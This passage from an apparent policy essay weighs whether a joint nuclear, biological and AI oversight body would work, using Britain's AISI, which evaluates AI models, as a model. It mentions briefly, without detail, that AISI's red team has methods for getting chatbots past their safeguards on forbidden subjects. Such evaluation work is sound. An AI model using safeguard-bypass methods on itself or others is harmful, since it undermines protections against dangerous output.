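Advocates of a joint body could point to AISI as a small version of what they want. It employs virologists, hackers and experts on persuasion, who share software, computers, managers and contacts with developers. The Red Team's methods work on a chatbot whether the forbidden subject is germs or hacking. AISI's record shows no trouble like the American CBRN office had with its merger, but AISI hired people for a new purpose and didn't have to combine two existing offices.

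I think the more likely explanation is that AISI deals with one technology and brings in specialists for each kind of harm the technology might cause.

 

If the government also asked AISI to check virus laboratories that used no AI, its programme managers, secure computers and virologists would still be useful. Its Inspect software, methods for getting past safeguards and agreements with AI developers would not. Testing AI models is most of what unites AISI's teams, and a joint body's nuclear, biological and AI divisions would not have that in common.

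The virologists may be the best staff to share between divisions. In a joint body, they could use their expertise to judge a chatbot's answers about viruses one month and assess a suspicious outbreak the next. Nuclear specialists could also help test AI systems without leaving nuclear work, as NNSA's did. The AI researchers would have less to offer the other divisions, except where those divisions used AI or faced people who did.

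Nobody appears to have published an outside evaluation that compares the British, American and European designs, or NNSA's work with Anthropic. The British and American institutes have tested several models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, but they were assessing the models, not the institutes' designs. A fair comparison would involve giving the same model to a team with its own specialists and to one that borrows them, then checking which found more real dangers and how many false alarms each raised. Outsiders would find this hard to do because AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.
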